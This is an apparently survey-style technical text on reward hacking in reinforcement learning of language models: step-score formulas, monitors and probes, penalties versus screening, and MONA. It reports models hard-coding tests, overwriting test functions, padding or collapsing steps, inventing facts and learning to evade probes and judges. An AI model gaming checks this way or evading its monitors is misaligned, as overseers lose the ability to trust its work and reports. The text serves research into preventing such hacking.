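The minimum removes the reward for length, but not every reward for avoiding the problem, as the same invented scores show:

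| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Solution with a wrong step | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Ten planning steps, no calculation | 0.8 ten times | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| One planning step, no calculation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ten planning steps are now no better than one, but either still beats the correct solution.

With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The model reached about the same average accuracy as one rewarded for right answers, in about 30% as many updates. The paper reports 49.3% and 48.3%, respectively, but the five results behind the first figure also average 48.3%. These figures come from each run's best saved version, so they exclude what happened later. Around update 270, step scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern in every run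 that relied on step scores alone.

If the coding agent's reward is its lowest step score, approved steps can't make up for a decision to hard-code that a reviewer rejects. But a single false flag also ruins the score of a sound attempt. At a false-flag rate of 2% per step, using 10 steps instead of 50 cuts the chance of at least one false flag from 64% to 18%, so this scoring rewards the agent for writing fewer, larger steps.

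### Formulas that favour too many or too few steps

Cheng and colleagues also saw a model put its whole solution into a single step. Their program started a new step at each blank line, so the model did this by leaving out blank lines. The cause was their baseline, the average step score, which they subtracted from every step's score. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total score of 0.5, a one-step solution ends up with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while a ten-step solution ends up with 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. They fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

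Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found the same collapse with a different formula in *ScalePRM*. Their evaluator is a 14-billion-parameter language model that judges each step in writing and then gives a verdict $y$ on the whole solution, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 maths problems with GRPO. One formula, taken from earlier work, gives each of a solution's $K$ steps a score of $+1/K$ if it is correct and $-1/K$ if it is not. The model trained with this formula learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

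Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by $K$, since a single correct step scores 1 and each of ten correct steps scores 0.1. The division can't be the whole explanation, because the ten scores still add up to 1. The formula also subtracts the average step score from each step. If that average is 0.1, the ten-step solution gets a total of 0 and the one-step solution gets 0.9, which is the effect Cheng and colleagues described. The evaluator also contributed, because it usually approved the first part of the single long step.

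Another formula produced the opposite behaviour. It combined the verdict with the share of steps that the evaluator approved, where $k$ of $n$ steps are correct:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

The model began to split simple operations into many small steps. At update 80 it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and at update 270 it used 39 for a problem of the same type. Both answers were right. Of the four formulas the team compared, this one produced the lowest accuracy across the benchmarks.

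Extra steps raise the score only if the solution contains a mistake, since $k/n$ is already 1 when every step is approved. A failed solution with four good steps and one bad one scores 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Splitting the four good steps into 19 raises this to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the spread of scores within the group. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, and half score 0.32 and half 0.38, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had solved the problem.

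The formula with the best accuracy used the step judgements only to cancel the penalty for correct steps in rejected solutions and the reward for wrong steps in accepted ones. But without a penalty for extra steps, its solutions also grew longer throughout training, and the evaluator found few of the mistakes in them.

A penalty on the number of steps stops this growth, but it can favour shortcuts. In the earlier example, the coding agent's honest fix took eight steps and hard-coding took four. A penalty of 0.05 per step would subtract 0.4 from the reward for the honest fix and 0.2 from the reward for hard-coding, widening the gap that the approval reward has to make up for.

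### High scores without a solution

When training with the minimum broke down at update 270, the model was answering maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because they contain no mathematical mistakes and it scores each step using only the text up to that point, regardless of whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable with reward models that score steps this way.

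Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found much the same with a better evaluator, the 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Zhang and colleagues that scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*. They used its lowest step score as the reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model's entire answer to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

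One possible remedy is an evaluator that reads the whole response and writes out its judgement, like the one in *ScalePRM*. It could detect a missing solution. But when Rahman and colleagues based the reward only on the evaluator's final verdict, the model learned to add a second problem that it could solve. In one response, it said a walk takes 2.5 minutes instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the evaluator gave the response full marks. Within 50 to 100 updates, the average reward was 1.0 and accuracy on the benchmarks was near zero. An evaluator that judged only the final answer failed in the same way, but not until about update 400.

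Format rules stopped this by having a program give 0 to any response that didn't have exactly one answer section, one marked result and nothing after the answer. With these rules, training on the best evaluator's verdicts raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known right answers. The rules don't use the known answers, so they don't bring back the flaws of an outcome reward, but they also don't make the evaluator better at judging reasoning. If the coding agent has to submit exactly one patch with nothing after it, it can easily comply with a hard-coded patch.

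### Bringing the outcome back

Such experience made step scores unpopular as a training reward. Cheng and colleagues recount that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Liu and colleagues write that outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning because step scores are noisy, perhaps from too few step labels, and lead to severe reward hacking. Researchers still use step scores, but they now often combine them with a check on the result, for example in mathematics, programming and database queries.

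Checking answers to a small share of the problems can make training more stable. Cheng and colleagues provided known answers for 800 of their 8,000 problems and used step scores throughout. With the minimum formula, this prevented the collapse into greetings and raised the larger maths model's average accuracy to 53.3%. About 4.5 of the 5 points gained over step scores alone came from a single benchmark, so the evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for better reasoning. With the sum formula, training still collapsed at update 25 despite the known answers.

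The mixture can also fail through the answer checker. In a run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training was stable until update 361. Then the checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and by update 365 training had collapsed. The team tried using a program to detect repeated text and give such responses no reward, but the model switched to repeating itself in different words.

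*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar conflict in an agent that edits videos. When the step scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. It did worse than an agent trained on outcomes alone on all but one type of task. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. After that, though, the outcome is the only reward, so training again rewards any exploit of it.

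Some developers reward good steps only if the final result is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, describes web agents that earned rewards for individual steps and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only after a success removes that incentive, but it also leaves no reward at the start of training, when every attempt fails and step rewards would be most useful. The guide therefore recommends applying this condition only to rewards for extras such as efficiency, and loosening it early in training. Rewards for safety and correct structure stay in place even when the attempt fails, and rewards for progress depend on a check of the page's state.

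Liu and colleagues' Posterior-GRPO, a method for training code-generation models, makes the same condition strict. A separate model scores the reasoning, and its score counts only if the code passes the tests. This avoids rewarding reasoning that looks good but produces code that fails. However, hard-coded solutions pass the tests more often than honest ones do. Even with a perfect reviewer, the condition doubles the bonus needed, as it did for the one-time bonus for honest fixes.

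An imperfect reviewer makes the condition much more expensive. Take the earlier reviewer who endorses 83% of honest fixes and 39% of hard-coded ones. For a bonus $w$ that depends on passing the tests, honest fixes come out ahead if

$$0.5\,(1 + 0.83w) > 0.9\,(1 + 0.39w),$$

which requires $w > 6.25$. Without the condition, 0.91 was enough. Hard-coded patches pass more often, so they collect the reviewer's mistaken approvals more often too. If the reviewer endorsed more than 46% of them, no bonus would be large enough.

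### Unsound reasoning that reads well

A model that had learned to write convincing but faulty reasoning would be harder to catch than one that answers maths problems with birthday greetings. Tiwari and colleagues found signs of such reasoning when they trained the same small model on scores from another evaluator, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step. They used its score for the last step as the reward. The model's solutions were elaborate, and the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%.

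To find out how much of the gain was style, they took solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording brought it down to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but that doesn't make it better reasoning, since the model still solved almost none of the training problems.

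Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That seems too broad for an experiment with one small model on problems far beyond its ability. The model had little chance of earning a high score through correct reasoning, and a stronger model might have responded to the same reward by solving more problems. Still, the experiment shows that training can produce a style the evaluator overrates.

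Ordinary tests may miss that weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from *ProcessBench*, the scores from two 7-billion-parameter evaluators, one of them a larger Skywork model, usually changed by less than 0.1. Style seemed to have little effect on either evaluator, but both were inconsistent at catching errors in logic. In *ScalePRM*, an evaluator that explained each judgement scored slightly lower on *ProcessBench* than one that didn't (65.7 against 67.5), but training with it produced the better model (47.4% against 44.1% across six benchmarks). A developer therefore learns more from a trial training run than from a benchmark score alone.

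A trial run reveals an exploit only if the developer has a reliable measure to compare with the step scores. In these experiments, the warning sign was that step scores rose while the number of right answers stayed low or fell. But if the coding agent hard-codes the answers to the tests and adds a plausible explanation of the fault, the visible tests pass and the evaluator gives high scores. Both measures then rise together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the exploit.

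Using several evaluators might help, because the two that Tiwari and colleagues trained against failed in different ways. Liu and colleagues report that combining reward models makes them harder to exploit but doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the evaluator as the model changes, so that it learns from the model's latest mistakes. The results depend heavily on where the new labels come from. PRIME, one of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, updates its step scores during training using the final outcomes. This removes the need to label steps, but on the coding task the evaluator would learn to associate hard-coding with success. Labels produced by the model itself can change as the model changes. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers for agreeing with the most common of 16 attempts, training went well for about 150 updates, then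 collapsed as the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

*What Broke & Why* proposes training without a learned scorer. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own attempts, and training compares the probability it gave each token with the probability a teacher model would have given that token. This provides a signal at every token and leaves no separate scorer to exploit, but the guide adds that the teacher has to be valid. If the teacher hard-codes tests, the student will learn to do so too.

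New human labels can avoid the flaws of the tests, but they are expensive. To catch hard-coding, reviewers would have to examine patches that pass the tests and already have high step scores, as well as convincing failures like those Lightman and colleagues selected.

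## Penalising or discarding steps that look unintended

An evaluator can look only for signs of unintended behaviour instead of scoring every step, and the test result can remain the reward for everything else. Such an evaluator is called a *monitor* or detector. It may be a language model that reads the agent's work, or a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal values as input while the network processes the text. The developer must then decide how a flag should change the training update.

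### Three changes to the update

Let $m_i$ be 1 if the monitor flags attempt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A *penalty* of size $p$ changes the reward before GRPO compares the attempts:

$$r_i' = r_i - p\,m_i.$$

*Screening* leaves the flagged attempts out of the update. If $K$ is the set of unflagged attempts, the update becomes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

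and GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation in $\hat A_i$ over $K$ alone.

*Advantage modification*, which Wu and Tang (2026) propose in *From Rebound to Remedy*, replaces the yes-or-no flag with a graded suspicion score $s_i$. They first compare each score with the rest of the group,

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\max(\mathrm{std}(s),\,0.1)},$$

and then lower the reward of attempts with above-average scores in one of two ways:

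$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha\max(z_i,0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i' = r_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)\ \text{ if } z_i>0.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $z=0$ towards 1. Attempts with low scores get no bonus, since a bonus would reward the model for lowering its score.

A monitor can also flag single steps. The developer then subtracts the penalty from $\Psi_t$ only for the tokens in the flagged step, so a correct diagnosis in a hard-coded attempt is not penalised. Screening a single step means setting its $\Psi_t$ to zero, which may achieve little. If the monitor flags the decision to hard-code but misses the step that writes the patch, the patch's tokens still receive +0.42 when the tests pass.

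### How good the monitor has to be

Suppose the monitor flags hard-coded attempts with probability $q$ and honest ones with probability $f$. With a penalty, an honest fix is worth $0.5 - fp$ and hard-coding is worth $0.9 - qp$, so the honest route wins only if

$$(q-f)\,p > 0.4.$$

If a monitor catches 90% of hard-coded attempts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the penalty must exceed 0.47. For the earlier code reviewer, it must exceed 0.91, the same as the approval bonus, because penalising flagged attempts and rewarding unflagged ones differ only by a constant. If the monitor flags honest work as often as hard-coding, no penalty is large enough.

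With the better monitor and a penalty of 1, 100 attempts at the start of training look like this:

| Intervention | Attempts used | Average credit, honest | Average credit, hard-coded | Total credit for hard-coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 honest, 20 hard-coded | −0.08 | +0.32 | +6.4 |
| Penalty | 80 honest, 20 hard-coded | +0.09 | −0.36 | −7.2 |
| Screening | 76 honest, 2 hard-coded | −0.01 | +0.39 | +0.8 |

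With the penalty, training discourages hard-coding instead of encouraging it. Screening reduces the encouragement to about an eighth, but training still favours hard-coding because the two exploits that the monitor missed receive more reward than the honest fixes they are compared with. Hard-coding therefore keeps spreading, but more slowly. If it reaches 90% of attempts, screening discards about four fifths of the data, and nearly half of what remains is hard-coded.

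A penalty can also discourage the idle remark about customer data if the monitor flags it, whereas screening only withholds credit that was zero on average. Any monitor that reads only the transcript will again miss compliance motivated by reward when the model doesn't write down that motive, though a probe might detect it in principle.

### Penalties and screening in practice

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested both interventions on models that discover an exploit by themselves. Their work began in December 2025 with a single coding benchmark. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems, with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for properly formatted code. The model could exploit a loophole by replacing the function that ran the tests with its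 own version. The problem text named the function but didn't hint that it could be replaced.

Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of cases. It discovered the exploit after 80 to 100 updates, and by the end of training it hacked in 79% of evaluation cases. The team then repeated the training with several monitors, running each combination three times and setting the penalty equal to the reward for passing.

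| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Random errors, 90% or 70% accurate | Less hacking than with screening (15% on average at 90% accuracy), but a larger loss of coding skill | More hacking, smaller loss of coding skill |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One run of three learned to hack |
| Language-model judge | Some protection, with a marked loss of coding skill | Two runs of three learned to hack |

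Under screening, hacking rose above zero even with the perfect monitor, although no successful hack ever entered an update. Some correct solutions also replaced the test function. The monitor didn't flag these as hacks, so training kept reinforcing the replacement, and the model began to do it in incorrect solutions too.

In one run with the 90% accurate monitor, the model learned to hack despite the penalty, and the detection condition suggests why. The average reward for a hack was $0.5 + 3 - 0.9\times 3 = 0.8$. For an honest attempt with a chance $h$ of success, it was $0.5 + 3h - 0.1\times 3 = 0.2 + 3h$, which is more than 0.8 only if $h$ exceeds 20%. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start, so hacking had the higher average reward on the harder ones. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, below that of any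 honest attempt, but it would also have taken more reward from wrongly flagged solutions.

The team also tried *inoculation prompting*, which permits the exploit instead of punishing it. During training, the developer adds an instruction telling the model to exploit loopholes, then removes it afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to hack only on request. The method gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs, and the instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

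### Longer training and unfamiliar exploits

Three runs is a small sample, and the later results are less encouraging. Wong and colleagues doubled the length of training to 400 updates and ran each experiment ten times. They also trained the new probe on examples of deception from other settings, whereas the December probe was trained on hacks from this environment. Training on other settings is a fairer test, because a developer who already had examples of the hacks would probably just close the loophole. With a penalty based on this probe or on a language-model judge, the model learned to hack in most runs.

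Part of the explanation may be that the penalty was too small to offset the extra reward from hacking, even if the probe had stayed as accurate as it was at the start. On a test set from the coding environment, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and about 10% of other responses, so a penalty of 3 lowered the average reward for hacks by $0.41 \times 3 \approx 1.2$ more than for other responses. Before penalties, a hack earned an average of 1.95 more than an honest attempt at the 35% success rate that Wong and colleagues give for the time when hacking breaks out.

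But it didn't stay that accurate, because the models learned to evade both kinds of monitor. A simulated monitor that was right 70% of the time, with random errors, has almost the same difference between its detection rate and its false-flag rate (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). Yet it did as well as the real monitors or better, because its random errors gave the model no pattern to learn.

As with process reward models, a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its performance during training. Four language-model judges did about equally well on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones held up better once training began. Models trained with the judge GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

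Light or rare penalties failed to stop the hacking. Heavier ones suppressed it more often, but they also made the monitor's verdict a larger part of what the model was optimising. When a graded penalty had twice the weight of the correctness reward, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Screening with probes looked better here than in December, but screening with judges brought no benefit. Unlike penalties, screening did not measurably shift the model's internal representations away from the probe. In some screened runs, the model still learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe had made from the start.

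Wong and colleagues recommend setting monitors to catch more hacks even if they raise more false alarms. Lowering the coding probe's threshold raised detections from 51% to 88% and false flags from 10% to 40%. This improves a penalty only slightly, because the gap between the two rates, $q-f$, rises from 0.41 to 0.48. It makes a much bigger difference to screening, where the share of hacks that go undetected falls from 49% to 12%, although the developer also discards 40% of the good attempts.

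Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Without one, all ten runs learned to hack when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only six did when it could solve 49%. Similarly, Wu and Tang found that the lower they set the limit on how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the sooner their models started hacking. Wong and colleagues also tested what they call dense rewards, with no clear result.

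They then applied these lessons in two other environments. In the first, a medical chat, the model got half the reward for endorsing a patient's wrong guess. Using a stronger judge with a lower threshold, along with easier questions, cut such answers by 23.2 percentage points, back to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. In the second, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded too much for detail, so it invented facts. The improved judge reduced this hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Even with the judge, the biographies scored 0.32 for factual correctness, compared with 0.49 for a model trained on the intended reward.

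The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed reductions in hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper concludes more cautiously that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

### Graded suspicion

Wu and Tang get their suspicion score from the model's internal activations, without using any examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence described taking a shortcut to a high score and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. An attempt's score is how far its activations point in that direction. In a coding environment where models could rewrite the tests, this score separated hacks from other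 attempts very well.

They trained two small models there, using $\alpha = 2$ in both formulas. "Solved" means correct solutions to new problems when the model could not touch the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacking | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
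| Subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Wu and Tang say the gap between the formulas arises because multiplication mainly affects attempts with high rewards, while subtraction takes the same amount from every attempt with the same score. Another likely reason is that $z$ measures suspicion relative to the group. Suppose all hacks have the same suspicion score and all honest attempts share a lower one. If 20% of the group hacks, a hack has $z = 2$, but if 90% does, $z$ is only 0.33. The deduction from a hack's reward of 3.5 therefore shrinks from 4 to 0.67 when hacking is common and the developer most needs the penalty.

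Multiplication avoids this if $\alpha$ is large enough. Since $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 for every suspicious attempt, $\alpha = 2$ always makes the factor negative. The hack with $z = 0.33$ then gets −0.6, less than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. With $\alpha = 1$, it would get about 1.5 and still score higher than the honest attempt. This fits Wu and Tang's results for Phi-4-mini, where hacking fell from 84.0% to 24.9% as $\alpha$ went from 1 to 2 and then levelled off. So although they describe the method as discounting the advantage, it seems to work by turning a high reward into a penalty.

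It is unclear whether the shortcut direction would survive longer training. Wu and Tang found that it stayed almost the same after reinforcement learning, but they checked only models trained without the suspicion score, so the training did not reward changing it. Their runs also lasted only 200 updates.

### Testing models instead of training them

A developer can also keep the detector out of training and use it to decide which finished models to reject. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that this is a much better use of it. In his example, a developer has a list of training methods, and 10% of the models they produce are aligned, meaning that they have the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 candidates, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned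 models pass, so

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

A developer who throws away every model that fails and tries another method will need between five and six candidates on average and end up with an aligned model half the time.

Suppose the developer instead trains on the test, and that a small change would make any misaligned model that fails pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will then probably make that change, so every model passes and the chance that a model is aligned stays at 10%. MacDermott notes that the 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% rests on a judgement about which change training would find.

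The 50% also depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently, as one reader pointed out. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way, so the chance that the model is aligned is back to 10%. The number of failures along the way would be a warning, if the developer heeded it. MacDermott also accepts that a weaker test helps less. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of getting an aligned model to about 2%.

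Screening attempts during training differs from this kind of selection because the attempts that pass are used to change the model. In the coding example, only 2 of the 78 attempts that pass the monitor are hard-coded, so a developer who picked one at random would rarely get a hard-coded patch. But training on all 78 makes hard-coding slightly more common in the next round, and this effect builds up over successive rounds.

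### The dispute over detectors in training

Critics of training on detectors think this loss is nearly unavoidable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that collects arguments from both sides, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. John Wentworth extends the objection to detectors that look only at a model's output. He argues that penalising visible misbehaviour fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that the remaining problems are harder to find and learn from.

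Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, objects to treating this use of internals as "the most forbidden technique". He thinks it would be a mistake not to find out whether it helps, though he doesn't claim that developers should already use it for their most capable models. He argues, in a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why outputs should be acceptable proxies but internals should not. Internals might even show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training.

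Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to keep a detector in reserve. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its internals, but one who trains on the internals may have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that internals are a broad category, so if training spoils one kind of probe, another may still work. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe during the run, which could make the model hard to probe by any means.

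The evidence so far partly supports each side. In a study by the research organisation FAR that the essay summarises, models trained with a lie detector that caught less than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, they became mostly honest. But spare detectors may be less independent than Nanda hopes. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges were language models with the same instructions, so the result doesn't show that a quite different kind of detector would also fail.

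*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many proxies for alignment. Developers therefore have to choose which proxies to train on and which to keep for testing. MacDermott's example makes a good case for keeping a detector for testing if it is easy to satisfy and hard to replace.

### What developers do with written reasoning

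A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, published in May 2026, the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning in the chain of thought during reinforcement learning so that monitors can keep relying on it. Penalising flagged reasoning can leave the behaviour in place and make it harder to see. This matters because reading the chain of thought is potentially far more effective than watching only actions and answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

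The policy has proved difficult to follow. According to the same announcement, some graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) had accidentally been shown the chain of thought, which affected released models. OpenAI corrected the reward and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

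OpenAI does shape its models' reasoning in other ways, such as deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to imitate examples of reasoning about safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that in the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage did not have access to the reasoning.

If graders can't see the chain of thought, step approval can't do most of what it was meant to do. A developer who follows this practice can still penalise the coding agent's commands and the patch it submits, but can't penalise the remark about copying customer data. Leaving that remark unpenalised means a monitor might still see similar remarks in the future.

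## Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Penalties and screening only help if a monitor recognises the unintended behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that tries to prevent multi-step exploits without such a monitor. Training adjusts each step according to that step's own score and ignores what happens later. The score includes *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its consequences.

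The Google DeepMind team was thinking of future systems whose strategies people may not understand well enough to judge. MONA is meant to prevent the agent from learning strategies in training that its overseer doesn't understand, whereas a better monitor would let people judge more of those strategies.

### Single-step and multi-step hacks

A *single-step* reward hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward. A *multi-step* reward hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. If the coding agent writes its patch in one command and the visible tests run immediately, hard-coding is a single-step hack.

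A multi-step hack could occur if the developer has no tests and asks the agent to write some before it fixes the bug. The agent could write tests that check only one easy date, then write a fix that works only for that date. The narrow tests earn no reward by themselves, and the fix would fail broader tests.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA*, which shares its short title with the paper, says the method assumes that people can judge one action more easily than a long sequence, and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. With several steps, an agent can use the early ones to tamper with the evaluation of the later ones. It can also reach new situations where people have little to go on except the measured reward. Both assumptions are plausible, but they depend on how much the developer counts as one step, because a single action can do a lot of damage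 if it is big enough.

### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the last step. The sum lets a reward at the end of an attempt strengthen a step near the beginning. MONA removes the sum and puts approval in its place:

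$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, often zero until the task is finished, and $r^A$ is the approval.

This method takes little new code. The developer cuts each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual policy-gradient update. A step can still be long enough for the agent to learn to plan within it. In the experiments with language models, a step could run to 4,096 tokens. The agent can also carry out long plans if the overseer approves of the steps.

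Suppose the overseer of the agent that writes its own tests scores broad tests 0.8 and narrow ones 0.7. She finds the narrow tests a little thin but doesn't suspect a trick. The agent's code then passes broad tests with probability 0.5 and narrow ones with probability 0.95.

| | Broad tests | Narrow tests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the tests | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Expected reward for the code | 0.5 | 0.95 |
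| Value of the test-writing step, ordinary training | 1.3 | 1.65 |
| Value of the test-writing step, MONA | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Under ordinary training, the overseer would have to score the narrow tests more than 0.45 lower than the honest alternative to remove the agent's incentive to choose them. With MONA, she only has to score them slightly lower, which she can do without detecting the exploit. If she scores both kinds of test equally, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either, and its choice depends on its habits from before training.

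MONA does not reduce the reward for hard-coding visible tests that the developer supplied, because the test result arrives in the same step as the patch. Hard-coding still earns 0.9 against 0.5, so approval still has to make up the 0.4 difference. MONA has the same effect on idle reasoning and reward-motivated compliance as step approval did.

### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on some part of the world if it could get a higher reward by controlling that part directly. They draw the training setup as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An earlier result for such diagrams is that an action creates a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through $X$, to a reward that counts for that action.

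In ordinary training, every later reward counts, and a path such as

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

reaches each of them. (In the diagram, $s_i$ comes directly after the action.) The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count for the action $a_i$. The paths to them go through $s_i$ and stop there, so the agent has a control incentive on that state and those two rewards but on nothing later.

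Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a useless step look promising. The theorem also depends on the diagram having no arrow from later states to $r^A_i$. If the overseer waits to see what happens and bases her approval on that, this arrow appears and the incentive to control those states returns.

Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. The overseer could happen to prefer the step that sets up an exploit. And a model may have goals that did not come from the reward and still pursue them over many steps.

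### Tests that the agent writes for itself

The first experiment closely resembles the example above. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model, which was not updated during training, scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

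Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They then trained it on 649 problems, ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA.

After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it switched to functions that always returned the same constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on good held-out tests. Agents in both groups had tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

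Both agents received the same rewards, including the score for their tests. Process supervision alone did not prevent the hack. When the reward for the code also counted towards the test-writing step, the agent learned to write tests that looked acceptable and made the code easy to write.

The result could still depend on the size of the rewards. A perfect test score earned only a tenth as much reward as a perfect code score, so in ordinary training the test score could do little to offset the benefit of easy tests. The length penalty added to that benefit because trivial code is short. Giving the test score more weight might have delayed the hack, but probably wouldn't have eliminated it if the evaluator gave correct, trivial tests full marks.

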